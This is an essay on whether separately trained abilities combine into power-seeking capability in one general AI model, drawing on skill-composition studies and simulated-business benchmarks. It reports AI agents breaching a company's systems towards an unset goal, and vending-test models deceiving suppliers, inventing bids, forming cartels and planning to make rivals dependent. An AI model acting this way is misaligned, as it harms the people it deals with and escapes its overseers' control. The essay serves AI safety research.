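# Whether separately useful abilities combine into power-seeking capability within one general AI model

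## The argument and the terms it uses

A general-purpose AI model is one trained system that can do many kinds of work, unlike a program that only plays Go or only translates. Companies use such models to write software, answer customers, draft contracts and plan projects. Researchers who study how an AI system might gain power over people have listed the abilities it would need, and employers already pay for many of them, including persuasion and programming. The question is whether a model that can use these abilities in separate jobs can also combine them to gain power.

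Suppose a software company uses an AI model to sell subscriptions by email, a bank uses it to write and repair code, a supermarket chain uses it to negotiate with suppliers, and a hospital uses it to plan the use of operating theatres months ahead. None of these customers needs all four abilities, but the developer supplies everyone with the same model, so one model has them all. A person who was exceptionally good at all four could gain a lot of influence in business or politics. The argument that the model could do so too runs as follows.

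1. Gaining and keeping power over people takes a set of component abilities, such as persuasion, hacking, planning and managing money.
2. Each component ability is useful in some ordinary job.
3. Developers train models to do ordinary jobs, and they find it cheaper to train one general model for all the jobs than a separate model for each.
4. So one general model comes to possess every component ability.
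5. A model that possesses every component ability can use them together towards one goal.
6. A model that can use them together towards one goal could gain and keep power over people if it tried.

The conclusion is that the general model has power-seeking capability, meaning it could gain and keep power over people if it tried. This leaves open whether the model has any disposition to try. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also separate capability from disposition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They say a loss of human control requires sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity.

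### Which abilities the argument is about

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the term "APS system" for the kind of system that would make power-seeking worth worrying about, one with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and business, military or political strategy. A system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. It has strategic awareness if these models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

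Carlsmith's definition requires superiority on only "some set" of the tasks, so a system could qualify without being good at all of them, and premise 1 may require more than an APS system needs. The definition also requires some abilities to work together. A language model that had absorbed an accurate picture of how power works, but did not use it in making plans, would lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. A system that only writes excellent business plans on request does not count as an agentic planner. AlphaGo, the Go program, does plan, but its model of the world covers only the board. The abilities need not all be in one model, since an APS system may consist of many smaller systems that interact. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low, aiming for conditions necessary for danger, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

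Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities relevant to loss of control, and describe the list as incomplete.

| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Acting autonomously, making and executing plans, delegating, using many tools, reaching short- and long-term goals despite obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others, including about the system's own aims and actions |
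| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself, the ways people can modify it, and its context, for example whether it is in a test |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round monitoring or disabling it |
| Persuasion | Convincing people to act in certain ways or to hold certain beliefs |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself in various circumstances |

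Both lists include planning, persuasion and a kind of awareness. They otherwise differ because Carlsmith's list covers tasks that win power, while the table mostly covers abilities that would let a system escape human control and stay out of it.

The table also raises a problem for premise 2. Planning, persuasion and theory of mind are plainly useful at work, and negotiators use all three. Situational awareness is useful too, since an assistant works better if it can take account of which tools it has. But hardly any employer wants a system that escapes monitoring or copies itself without permission. Employers do want similar abilities. Security firms pay people to get past a client's defences without setting off alarms, and system administrators move software to new servers and keep it running there. So for some entries the premise holds only if an ability carries over from the legitimate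 task to the illegitimate one. That seems likely for copying software, where the technical steps are much the same, and less certain for deceiving an overseer who is looking for deception. Experts also disagree about which combination of these abilities, and at what level, would be enough.

### What it means for a model to possess an ability

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and every copy of the model shares them. An instance is one running copy, and an episode is one continuous run of a model on a task, with its own context, tools and memory. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the example, the bank and the supermarket chain use the same weights but different instances, and information from the bank's episodes does not reach the supermarket's unless some scaffold carries it there.

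The same weights may fail at a task under one prompt and succeed under another, so it is unclear what "the model can do it" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer an account that draws on the philosophy of human ability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. To make this precise, they define doing X by choosing test cases and a success condition for each. They identify the model with the function that its weights and architecture compute, and count everything else, including the prompt wording and the scaffold, as background conditions. A model can then do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test cases whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

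Harding and Sharadin use a behavioural test to decide whether a model is "trying" to do something, and the term does not imply that the model has a will. Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and outputs 57. If adding explains the output, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question should not. If the prompt had also told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would stay at 57 when 23 became 24, so the model was not trying to add. An evaluator should discard such outputs and measure the success rate among the rest. The same test helps to detect a model that has memorised a benchmark, because the model fails on questions it has not seen.

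*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It counts a capability as present when performance, averaged over a range of questions and prompts, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A model that needs one peculiar prompt to do a task would pass Harding and Sharadin's test and could fail this one. The paper calls the capability in such cases latent, meaning that prompting or steering can bring it out, as opposed to absent, meaning that the model would need more training. Harding and Sharadin's more permissive standard is the right one for a question about danger, because the person who finds the peculiar prompt can use it again. Possession therefore means that a model reliably shows an ability under some suitable prompt and set-up.

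A model can possess an ability in this sense without being in a position to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were standing at the service line with a ball and racquet. Harding and Sharadin treat a content filter the same way. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs but lack the ability as deployed. Likewise, a model with no internet connection may possess the ability to hack even though it can't hack anything.

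### Three claims of increasing strength

With possession defined, the argument divides into three claims that are easy to run together.

- **Existence:** for every component ability, there is some AI system that possesses it.
- **Possession:** there is one model that possesses every component ability.
- **Joint exercise:** there is one model, and one set-up for an episode, in which the model reliably uses every component ability, each when needed, towards one goal.

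Joint exercise implies possession, and possession implies existence, but the reverse implications do not hold. If one program could hack and a different one could persuade, existence could be true and possession false. If a model was good at selling in some episodes and at coding in others, but failed whenever a task required both, possession could be true and joint exercise false.

The logical form shows where the strength comes from. Let R(m, e, a) mean that model m, in episode set-up e, reliably shows ability a when the episode calls for it. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is", and leaving aside for a moment the condition of a single goal, the claims are:

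- Existence: ∀a ∃m ∃e R(m, e, a)
- Possession: ∃m ∀a ∃e R(m, e, a)
- Joint exercise: ∃m ∃e ∀a R(m, e, a)

From each line to the next, "for every ability" moves one place to the right, past a "there is". Such a move always needs its own justification. A restaurant may serve each dish on its menu on some evening of the week without ever serving them all on the same evening. It might have only one oven, or the fish might come in on Fridays and the lamb on Sundays.

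Premises 1 to 4 support the move from existence to possession, since developers train one model for all the jobs and one set of weights therefore holds all the abilities. They do not support the move from possession to joint exercise, which is simply asserted in premise 5. That move swaps the order of the quantifiers, from "for each ability there is an episode in which the model shows it" to "there is an episode in which the model shows every ability". The premise may still be true, but it needs evidence beyond separate successes in sales, coding, negotiation and planning.

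Reliability is a further difficulty, even when one set-up suits every ability. Suppose a plan uses four abilities ten times each, any single failure ruins it, and failures are independent. If each use succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 1.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 40). At 99 per cent it works about 67 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 96. These assumptions are harsh, since an agent can often notice a mistake and try again. Still, the calculation shows how a model could be good at every ability on the list and nearly useless at combining them. It also implies that modest gains in reliability could make the model competent at the combination without it learning anything new.

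### Trying to do what nobody has prompted

Harding and Sharadin's account of capability depends on what a model would do if it tried. The statement "it would succeed if it tried" is still meaningful, and may be true, for a combination of abilities that no one has ever prompted, but there is no direct evidence for or against it. An evaluator can test a small task by writing a prompt and looking at the output, but nobody can run the full trial of gaining power over people in the world. Harding and Sharadin themselves consider capabilities that would be dangerous to train into a model unlikely ever to have a good benchmark, and they warn against ability claims that rest on a very narrow range of attempts. If a model never attempts the combination, no outputs pass their test and there is no success rate to compute. Judgements therefore have to rely on partial tests and extrapolation.

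An evaluator could write the plan into the prompt, telling the model to persuade someone to share a password, use it to enter a system, and then move the money. If the model carries out every step, it has shown that it can use these abilities in one episode. But the evaluator decided which ability to use and when, and that decision may have been the hard part. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with the model, and success under a detailed human plan seems to be mostly of the latter kind. Such success would worry anyone concerned about misuse, but it is weaker support for the conclusion that the model itself has power-seeking capability.

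Defining ability through trying also faces an old objection. A person may be able to dance but freeze whenever she tries to, because the attempt makes her nervous. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) handle such cases by letting the person try a different action. On their analysis, John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that, if he tries it, he swims across. Harding and Sharadin note that their own account can include this amendment. It suits power-seeking rather well, because people gain power through other actions, such as winning an election or buying out a rival, which in turn consist of smaller acts. Likewise, a model could be able to gain power without representing power as its aim, so long as some course of action available to it led to power.

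Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is to a text-generating model by the probability that the model produces text that carries it out. By this measure, a combination of abilities could be barely available in ordinary use, because nothing in the prompts or the training made it likely, but readily available under a different prompt. The four employers might watch their instances for years without seeing the relevant behaviour, and learn little about what the model would do for a fifth customer who asked for all four abilities at once.

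### What could close the gap

Even if one set of weights holds all the abilities, the model needs several other things to use them together, most of which lie outside the weights. The abilities need a shared context, so that what the model learns in a negotiation is available when it writes code. If the work outgrows that context, the scaffold has to supply memory. The model also needs tools and permissions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, such as an internet connection or cloud computing, from permissions, such as authority to execute code, open accounts or make payments, and they add the criticality of the systems the AI touches. The model needs time, because gaining power is rarely quick. It needs a goal that spans the separate tasks, which neither the sales job nor the coding job provides. A user could supply one, or training could instil one that nobody intended. The model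 also needs judgement about when to use each ability.

Customers want most of these for their own reasons, the exception being a goal directed at power, which no ordinary employer is paying for. An assistant that remembers last month's work, has access to the company's accounts and can run for days is worth more than one that starts afresh with each request. The commercial pressure that premise 3 relies on to combine the abilities in one model therefore also favours set-ups in which the model could use them together.

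The evidence on how far the gap has closed changed during 2026. In a February report, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments, and that this degree of integration was beyond current systems. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) is a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. In it, Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and chaired the February report, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

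The February judgement now needs qualification. Agents did combine abilities outside a laboratory, towards a goal that nobody had set them. But they breached one company's computers, which drew mainly on technical abilities and a willingness to break rules, and people stopped them. This fell far short of gaining and keeping power over people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that such systems will remain controllable.

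Judgement about which ability to use is harder to supply from outside the model than memory or permissions, and researchers have studied it mostly on small tasks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, gave open-source language models examples of simple linguistic and logical tasks, then tested them on composite tasks that required the same skills together. The examples sometimes worsened performance, because the models generally struggled to recognise which skills applied and to assemble them correctly. Matching the examples to the steps of the composite task improved performance, which suggests that at least part of the difficulty was in selecting and ordering the skills. Testing each skill separately would not reveal this problem.

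A combination can also fail for reasons other than selection. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses operations on data structures as a controlled setting and distinguishes three bottlenecks: continuing over longer sequences, switching between skills, and handling steps that depend on something much earlier in the sequence. A model could overcome any one of these and still be limited by the others. For example, more running time would not help a model that switches badly between skills.

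## Language models that learn two facts or two skills separately

Researchers can test premise 5, the step from having abilities to using them together, on a very small scale. They teach a model two facts or two skills separately, then give it a problem that needs both.

It is hard to be sure that a language model learned two facts or skills separately, because its enormous training text already contains many combinations. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by choosing combinations at random. It picked k skills from a list of N and asked the model to write a text that used all k. With 100 skills there are 4,950 pairs but about 3.9 million sets of four, so a model has probably never seen most of the sets it is tested on. A follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), tested whether smaller models can learn to combine many skills from examples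 that combine only a few. Random choice makes memorisation unlikely but does not exclude it, and a grader still has to judge whether a text uses each skill. Many later experiments instead use invented facts and functions, which appear in no earlier text and have one correct answer.

### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 couples and a birthplace for one partner in each. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Answering the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two steps, or hops, first from Russ to Hay and then from Hay to Showing.

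The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. Each fact appeared in a separate document and in 30 different wordings. For 450 of the couples, the training also included the two-hop question, once with a step-by-step answer and once with only the name of the city, so the models had practice at combining the facts. For the other 243 couples, the training included only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

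Suppose Russ and Hay are among the 243. A model allowed to write out its reasoning writes that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, and gets the answer right. All four models did well when they could do this. When they had to name the city immediately, without writing out their reasoning, all four did no better than chance, although they recalled the separate facts perfectly. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability the model assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for the answer to another question chosen at random, so the models were not even partly succeeding.

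The models may fail because of the order in which they compute. They produce each new word in a single pass through a stack of layers in a fixed order. To answer at once, a model has to look up Hay in an early layer and Hay's birthplace in a later one. If the birthplace is stored in too early a layer, the pass has already moved beyond that layer by the time the model finds the name Hay. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50 per cent. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the higher ones, and the models still failed. An extra training signal that pushed the model to represent "Hay" internally halfway through did not help either.

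The researchers guess that the model learns Hay in two unconnected roles, as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. The internal form that lets the model produce the name may not work for looking up facts about Hay. Writing the name down would solve this, because the model then reads it as ordinary text.

The models did better when the two facts had appeared together. Llama 3 could answer some two-hop questions immediately if both facts about a couple were in the same training document. It could also do so without any training on the facts if they were in the prompt, even when mixed with facts about ten other couples. The same-document result is less impressive because a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing may simply associate them. Accuracy also fell to chance when facts about ten other couples separated the two relevant facts in the training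 document.

A final experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. The model learned, for example, that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator, which it could know only from its original training. Without writing out its reasoning, it answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. It knew about 65 per cent of the real facts when asked directly, so it succeeded in about a third of the cases where it knew the real fact. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact makes so much difference. The result shows that these models can combine separately learned facts internally, and that experiments with purely invented facts may understate how well they do it.

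The success with written reasoning also depended on training with step-by-step examples of this kind of question. Models trained without those examples remembered the separate facts just as well but were much worse at combining them, even when allowed to reason step by step in writing.

Balesni and colleagues were interested in oversight. If a model has to write down its reasoning to combine what it knows, a person or another model can read that reasoning. The failure without written reasoning matters less for capability, because an AI agent can usually write as much as it needs while working and keep its notes in the prompt. The 20 per cent result is also a reason not to rely on harmful plans being visible in writing.

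### Two invented functions

Skills are closer than facts to the abilities on Carlsmith's list. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes vowels, and another removes repeated neighbouring letters. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so the model could not infer from the names what they did. In the first stage of training, the model learned each function separately, until it could apply each one given only its name.

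In a composite problem, the model applies one function to the result of another, and the order can matter. For example, reducing double letters to single ones turns "noon" into "non", and removing the vowels then leaves "nn". Removing the vowels first gives "nn", which then reduces to "n". The researchers call a problem with two functions Level 2, one with three functions Level 3, and so on.

The second stage compared several kinds of further training. Some models practised single functions through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer without showing it how to get there. Others practised pairs of functions in the same way. A third group practised the same pairs through rejection fine-tuning, in which the model produces many solutions and learns to imitate only the correct ones. The test pairs used functions that had not appeared in any practice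 pair.

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised single functions solved about 90 per cent of single-function problems. If combining functions added no difficulty and errors were independent, it should have solved about 81 per cent of the pairs and 73 per cent of the triples. It solved far fewer, so accumulated small errors cannot be the main explanation. A lack of space for reasoning does not explain the gap either, because the models could write out their reasoning at length.

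Yuan and colleagues used another language model to sort the mistakes on three-function problems. Without reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the models ignored the combination in more than half of their answers, for instance by working out only one function. In more than 35 per cent, they misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was misapplying a single function. It also solved about 15 per cent of four-function problems, up from 1 per cent, although it had never practised combining more than two functions.

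Yuan and colleagues tested whether practice at combining functions gave the models a new ability or only made them produce right answers more often, by letting them answer each problem up to about a thousand times. On five-function problems, practice gave an advantage of 4 percentage points with one attempt and about 25 points with a thousand. If practice had only made right answers more frequent, the advantage should have shrunk with more attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar result with rules for rewriting symbols, where a model trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Neither result rules out that an unusual prompt would have brought out the ability without training.

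The finding most relevant to power-seeking is that practice at combining skills in one task can help a model combine skills in another. In the Countdown task, a model gets some numbers and has to reach a target with basic arithmetic. From 95, 14 and 18 it can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on both the single string functions and the basics of Countdown, and it solved about 17 per cent of the three-number problems. Further practice on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and practice that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent, although the model had never practised combining anything in Countdown. A model that had practised the pairs but lacked the basics of Countdown failed completely. So combining seems to be partly a skill of its own. If that is true more widely, a model could become better at a dangerous combination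 of skills without being trained on that combination.

However, the gain was modest, and the best model reached only about 6 per cent with four numbers. The string and sum tasks are also both short formal puzzles.

### How much practice, and of what kind

Other experiments also indicate that training models on separate skills is usually not enough for them to combine those skills. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They then tested the models on problems that needed both skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The models got better at harder versions of the problems they had practised, but improved little at the combined ones. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training did not reward combining skills.

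*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* supports this reply by comparing the two kinds of practice directly. Some models practised single operations on data structures, such as inserting one item into a list, and others practised whole sequences of operations. Models that practised single operations improved little on sequences, but those that practised sequences also maintained or improved their performance on single operations. The contrast was greatest on tasks that required working along several branches and merging the results. The models handled single operations almost perfectly in these tasks, but those that had practised only single operations fell to near zero on the longer combined tasks.

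The paper also gives a mathematical reason. Let ε be the model's error rate on single operations, measured over the situations in its training. Let C measure how well those situations cover the ones that come up in the combined task. Then, under the paper's assumptions,

probability of failing the combined task ≤ C × ε.

C is found by adding up how often a situation arises over all the steps of the combined task, dividing by how often it arose in training, and taking the largest ratio over all situations. With ten steps and perfect coverage, C is 10, so an error rate of 2 per cent guarantees a failure rate of at most 20 per cent. If one situation comes up five times as often in the combined task as in training, C rises to 50 and the bound on the failure rate rises to 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. If a situation in the combined task never came up in training, even a perfect record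 on single operations gives no guarantee.

This is a limit on what one can infer, and a model may do much better than the limit. But it describes the gap in premise 5 well. A model that practices selling and coding separately gets no practice at writing code to fulfill a promise it made to a customer an hour earlier.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills if it has seen no earlier examples of combining them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on an unfamiliar arithmetic in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 in scrambled order. The model first learned to carry out a series of operations and to undo a single operation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems, where each answer feeds into the next problem.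 The model improved a great deal if its earlier training had included some chains of two, but otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it had the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan's group.

A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes gets right. Yuan's model practised on pairs, which it could often solve even before that practice if it had enough attempts. The small arithmetic model had to start with chains of three or more. The results in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) fit this explanation. On problems with four string functions, models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 per cent accuracy, even with double the training budget. Models that first imitated worked solutions to combined problems reached about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning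 then raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent.

Once a model can do small combinations, practising them also improves its performance on somewhat larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) builds two-part problems by feeding the answer of one existing problem into another. Training on these raised accuracy on three-part problems from about 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from about 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. Practice does not help equally with all combinations. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) followed a model as it learned the arithmetic game Countdown and classified its solutions by their shape. The model learned to handle problems with more numbers and calculations with shapes it had not seen, but it kept having trouble with certain lopsided shapes, even when they involved no more steps than others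 it could manage.

Choosing the right skill seems easier to learn than chaining skills together. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught the same small model two methods for their arithmetic problems, one working forwards from the start and the other backwards from the result. Each method suits one type of problem. At first the model picked a method at random and solved 47 per cent of the harder problems. Through reinforcement learning, it learned to match method to problem within about 40 training steps without being told which to use, and its accuracy eventually rose to 96 per cent. The choice was easy because there were only two methods, but the experiment suggests that a model can acquire some of the judgement premise 5 requires just from rewards for correct answers.

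### From string functions to persuasion and planning

These experiments refute premise 5 as a general rule. A model can be about 90 per cent reliable at each of several skills and still almost never solve a problem that needs three of them. It is much less clear whether this failure would protect anyone from a model that can persuade, plan and hack.

The toy tasks are easier than real ones partly because each string function's output is exactly what the next function needs. Persuasion and planning do not follow such a fixed order. A negotiator changes the plan in response to the other side, then changes tone to suit the new plan. Of the laboratory tasks, those with branches that merge come closest to this, and separate training failed most clearly on them. Practice on real tasks is also harder to arrange. A program can check a string instantly, but it may take months to find out whether a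 conversation helped a business strategy, and it may never be clear.

On the other hand, models learn persuasion and planning together from ordinary text, whereas the experiments deliberately kept A and B apart. Histories of election campaigns, accounts of frauds and books about negotiation all describe people who persuade according to a plan. Many ordinary jobs also combine the two. Selling subscriptions by email, for example, requires deciding whom to write to first and what to offer if they refuse. The experiment with one invented and one real fact also suggests that models combine knowledge from their original training more easily than knowledge taught in an experiment. The near-zero scores therefore probably understate how well a general model combines broad abilities.

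The models in these experiments were also weak by the standards of late 2026. Most had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, and Balesni and colleagues tested no models newer than early 2025. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. The difference between training on the parts separately and training on them combined is better supported, since several groups found it with different models and tasks. It also appeared in a small test of practical work. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on requests that needed one call to a software tool did not learn to handle requests that needed several, but it did well at both when trained on requests with several calls.

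Developers who want an agent to finish whole tasks have a reason to train it on whole tasks, and in these experiments doing so did not make the models worse at the parts. Commercial training is therefore likely to give agents practice at combining abilities, even if nobody intends to make them better at gaining power. Developers can't train a model on every combination because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. A useful model has to learn how to combine skills in cases that were not in its training.

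The main uncertainty is how broadly a model can apply what it learns about combining abilities. If combining is one general skill, a model that learns it by managing projects and fixing software could use it to persuade officials and break into networks, provided it has the component abilities. Yuan's test on unpractised functions and the transfer to Countdown support this view. If combining is instead many skills specific to particular kinds of task, a model could be excellent at office work and still be bad at a combination no employer asks for. The trouble with lopsided calculations suggests this, as does the finding that practice on sequences of data-structure operations helped only modestly when a new task also needed new skills. The evidence so far fits something in between, with models becoming capable of combinations close to ordinary work first. Many steps towards power are close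 to ordinary work, including raising money, recruiting allies and running an organisation.

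## Simulated businesses run by one model

A model that can combine two skills in a short puzzle may still fail to combine them over months of work. Running a business is a useful test because it takes thousands of small decisions that all serve one aim. Since early 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of simulated businesses to see how long they can keep making such decisions.

### A vending machine and $500

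In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave a model a simulated vending machine to run. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a search engine to look for popular products and nearby wholesalers, orders by email, and receives the goods in a storeroom a few days later. It cannot do physical tasks, so it instructs a second AI agent to fill the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Every morning it learns what customers have bought and whether it has new email.

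Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each firm. A formula determines what customers buy, based on each product's usual price and sensitivity to price changes, the weekday, the season, the weather and the choice of products in the machine.

Each of these jobs is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it has to record anything it will need later in a scratchpad or one of two databases. The run ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the model's net worth at the end, meaning its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

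Backlund and Petersson tested nine models five times each and had one person do the task once, through a chat window. The results for the person and four of the models were as follows.

| | Average net worth | Net worth in worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
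| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

These scores are dated, but the pattern is still instructive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the person on average and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed. But it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing. The comparison is rough because the person completed only 67 simulated days in five hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average and so had longer to earn. A single human run also doesn't show how much people's results vary, although the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they tried.

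### How a late delivery ended in an email to the FBI

Most of the failures began on the morning of a confirmed order's expected delivery date. The model assumed that the wholesaler had already delivered the goods, so it told the second agent to put them in the machine. The goods sometimes came later in the day, so the second agent reported an error. A person would have waited or checked the storeroom again that evening.

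In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model instead concluded that the system had failed. It misremembered the rules and expected the run to end after ten days without sales, when only ten days of unpaid fees would end it. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging $2 a day, the model took this for theft and reported it to the FBI's internet crime centre. The model still had most of its $500 when the software prompted it to carry on, but it replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to the police.

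Other models reacted differently to the same mistake. In one run, o3-mini stopped using its tools and, for about 1,300 messages, only wrote that it was about to use them. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a wholesaler of keeping its money and sent daily demands, with the notice of legal action going from 30 days in the first to one second in a later one. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

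Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input can't fully explain the failures, although language models often do worse with longer inputs. The text that a model sees grows until it reaches the limit of 30,000 tokens and then stays at that length. If this growth caused the failures, sales should have stopped before the text reached the limit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after reaching it, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the date a model reached the limit and the date it stopped selling was only 0.17.

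It may be part of the explanation, because GPT-4o mini did worse with a limit of 60,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 10,000. The comparison of dates is also weak evidence about forgetting, which begins only once the limit is reached and the model can no longer see old messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread any of them. But a larger memory would not have helped with the typical first mistake, in which the model misread an email it could still see.

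### Steadier models, and what they did to win

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year. It is harder because some suppliers quote absurd prices, deliver something other than what they promised, or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model has better tools for notes and reminders, and its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, give or take about $1,100. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The amounts aren't comparable with those of 2025, but Andon Labs found that the best models now used their tools at a constant rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model had slowed down after about 120 days. The best models also got low prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. According to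 Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

Backlund and Petersson chose a business for their test partly because acquiring capital and managing resources are dual-use abilities, needed in many valuable uses of AI and in many hypothetical scenarios where AI is dangerous. They acknowledged that developers who train models to score well on the test might improve the abilities it is meant to monitor. Premise 2 is therefore easy to accept for managing money, because the useful ability and the dangerous one are the same.

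Some models also used money and persuasion to gain control over others. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so it could dictate his prices, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. The news site Futurism reported that in a version of the test where several models run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers and broke agreements with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

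These are small examples of a model using several abilities together. In one episode, a model planned, negotiated, deceived and managed money, all to make a profit, without being told which ability to use when. Control over a rival was a means to that profit. But the stakes were imaginary, and the rivals were other AI agents, which may be easier to outwit than experienced traders.

Scores also depend on what a model is willing to do. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* (2026), Andon Labs found no such deception or power-seeking in Claude Opus 4.8, though the model still formed some cartels. It earned less than its predecessors. Unwillingness to cheat may not be the reason, because the model also did worse on one of the company's robotics tests. But when a model declines to cheat, a low score is weak evidence that it is unable to.

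### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a business that requires many more kinds of decision than a vending machine does. The model runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The model's score is the company's cash at the end.

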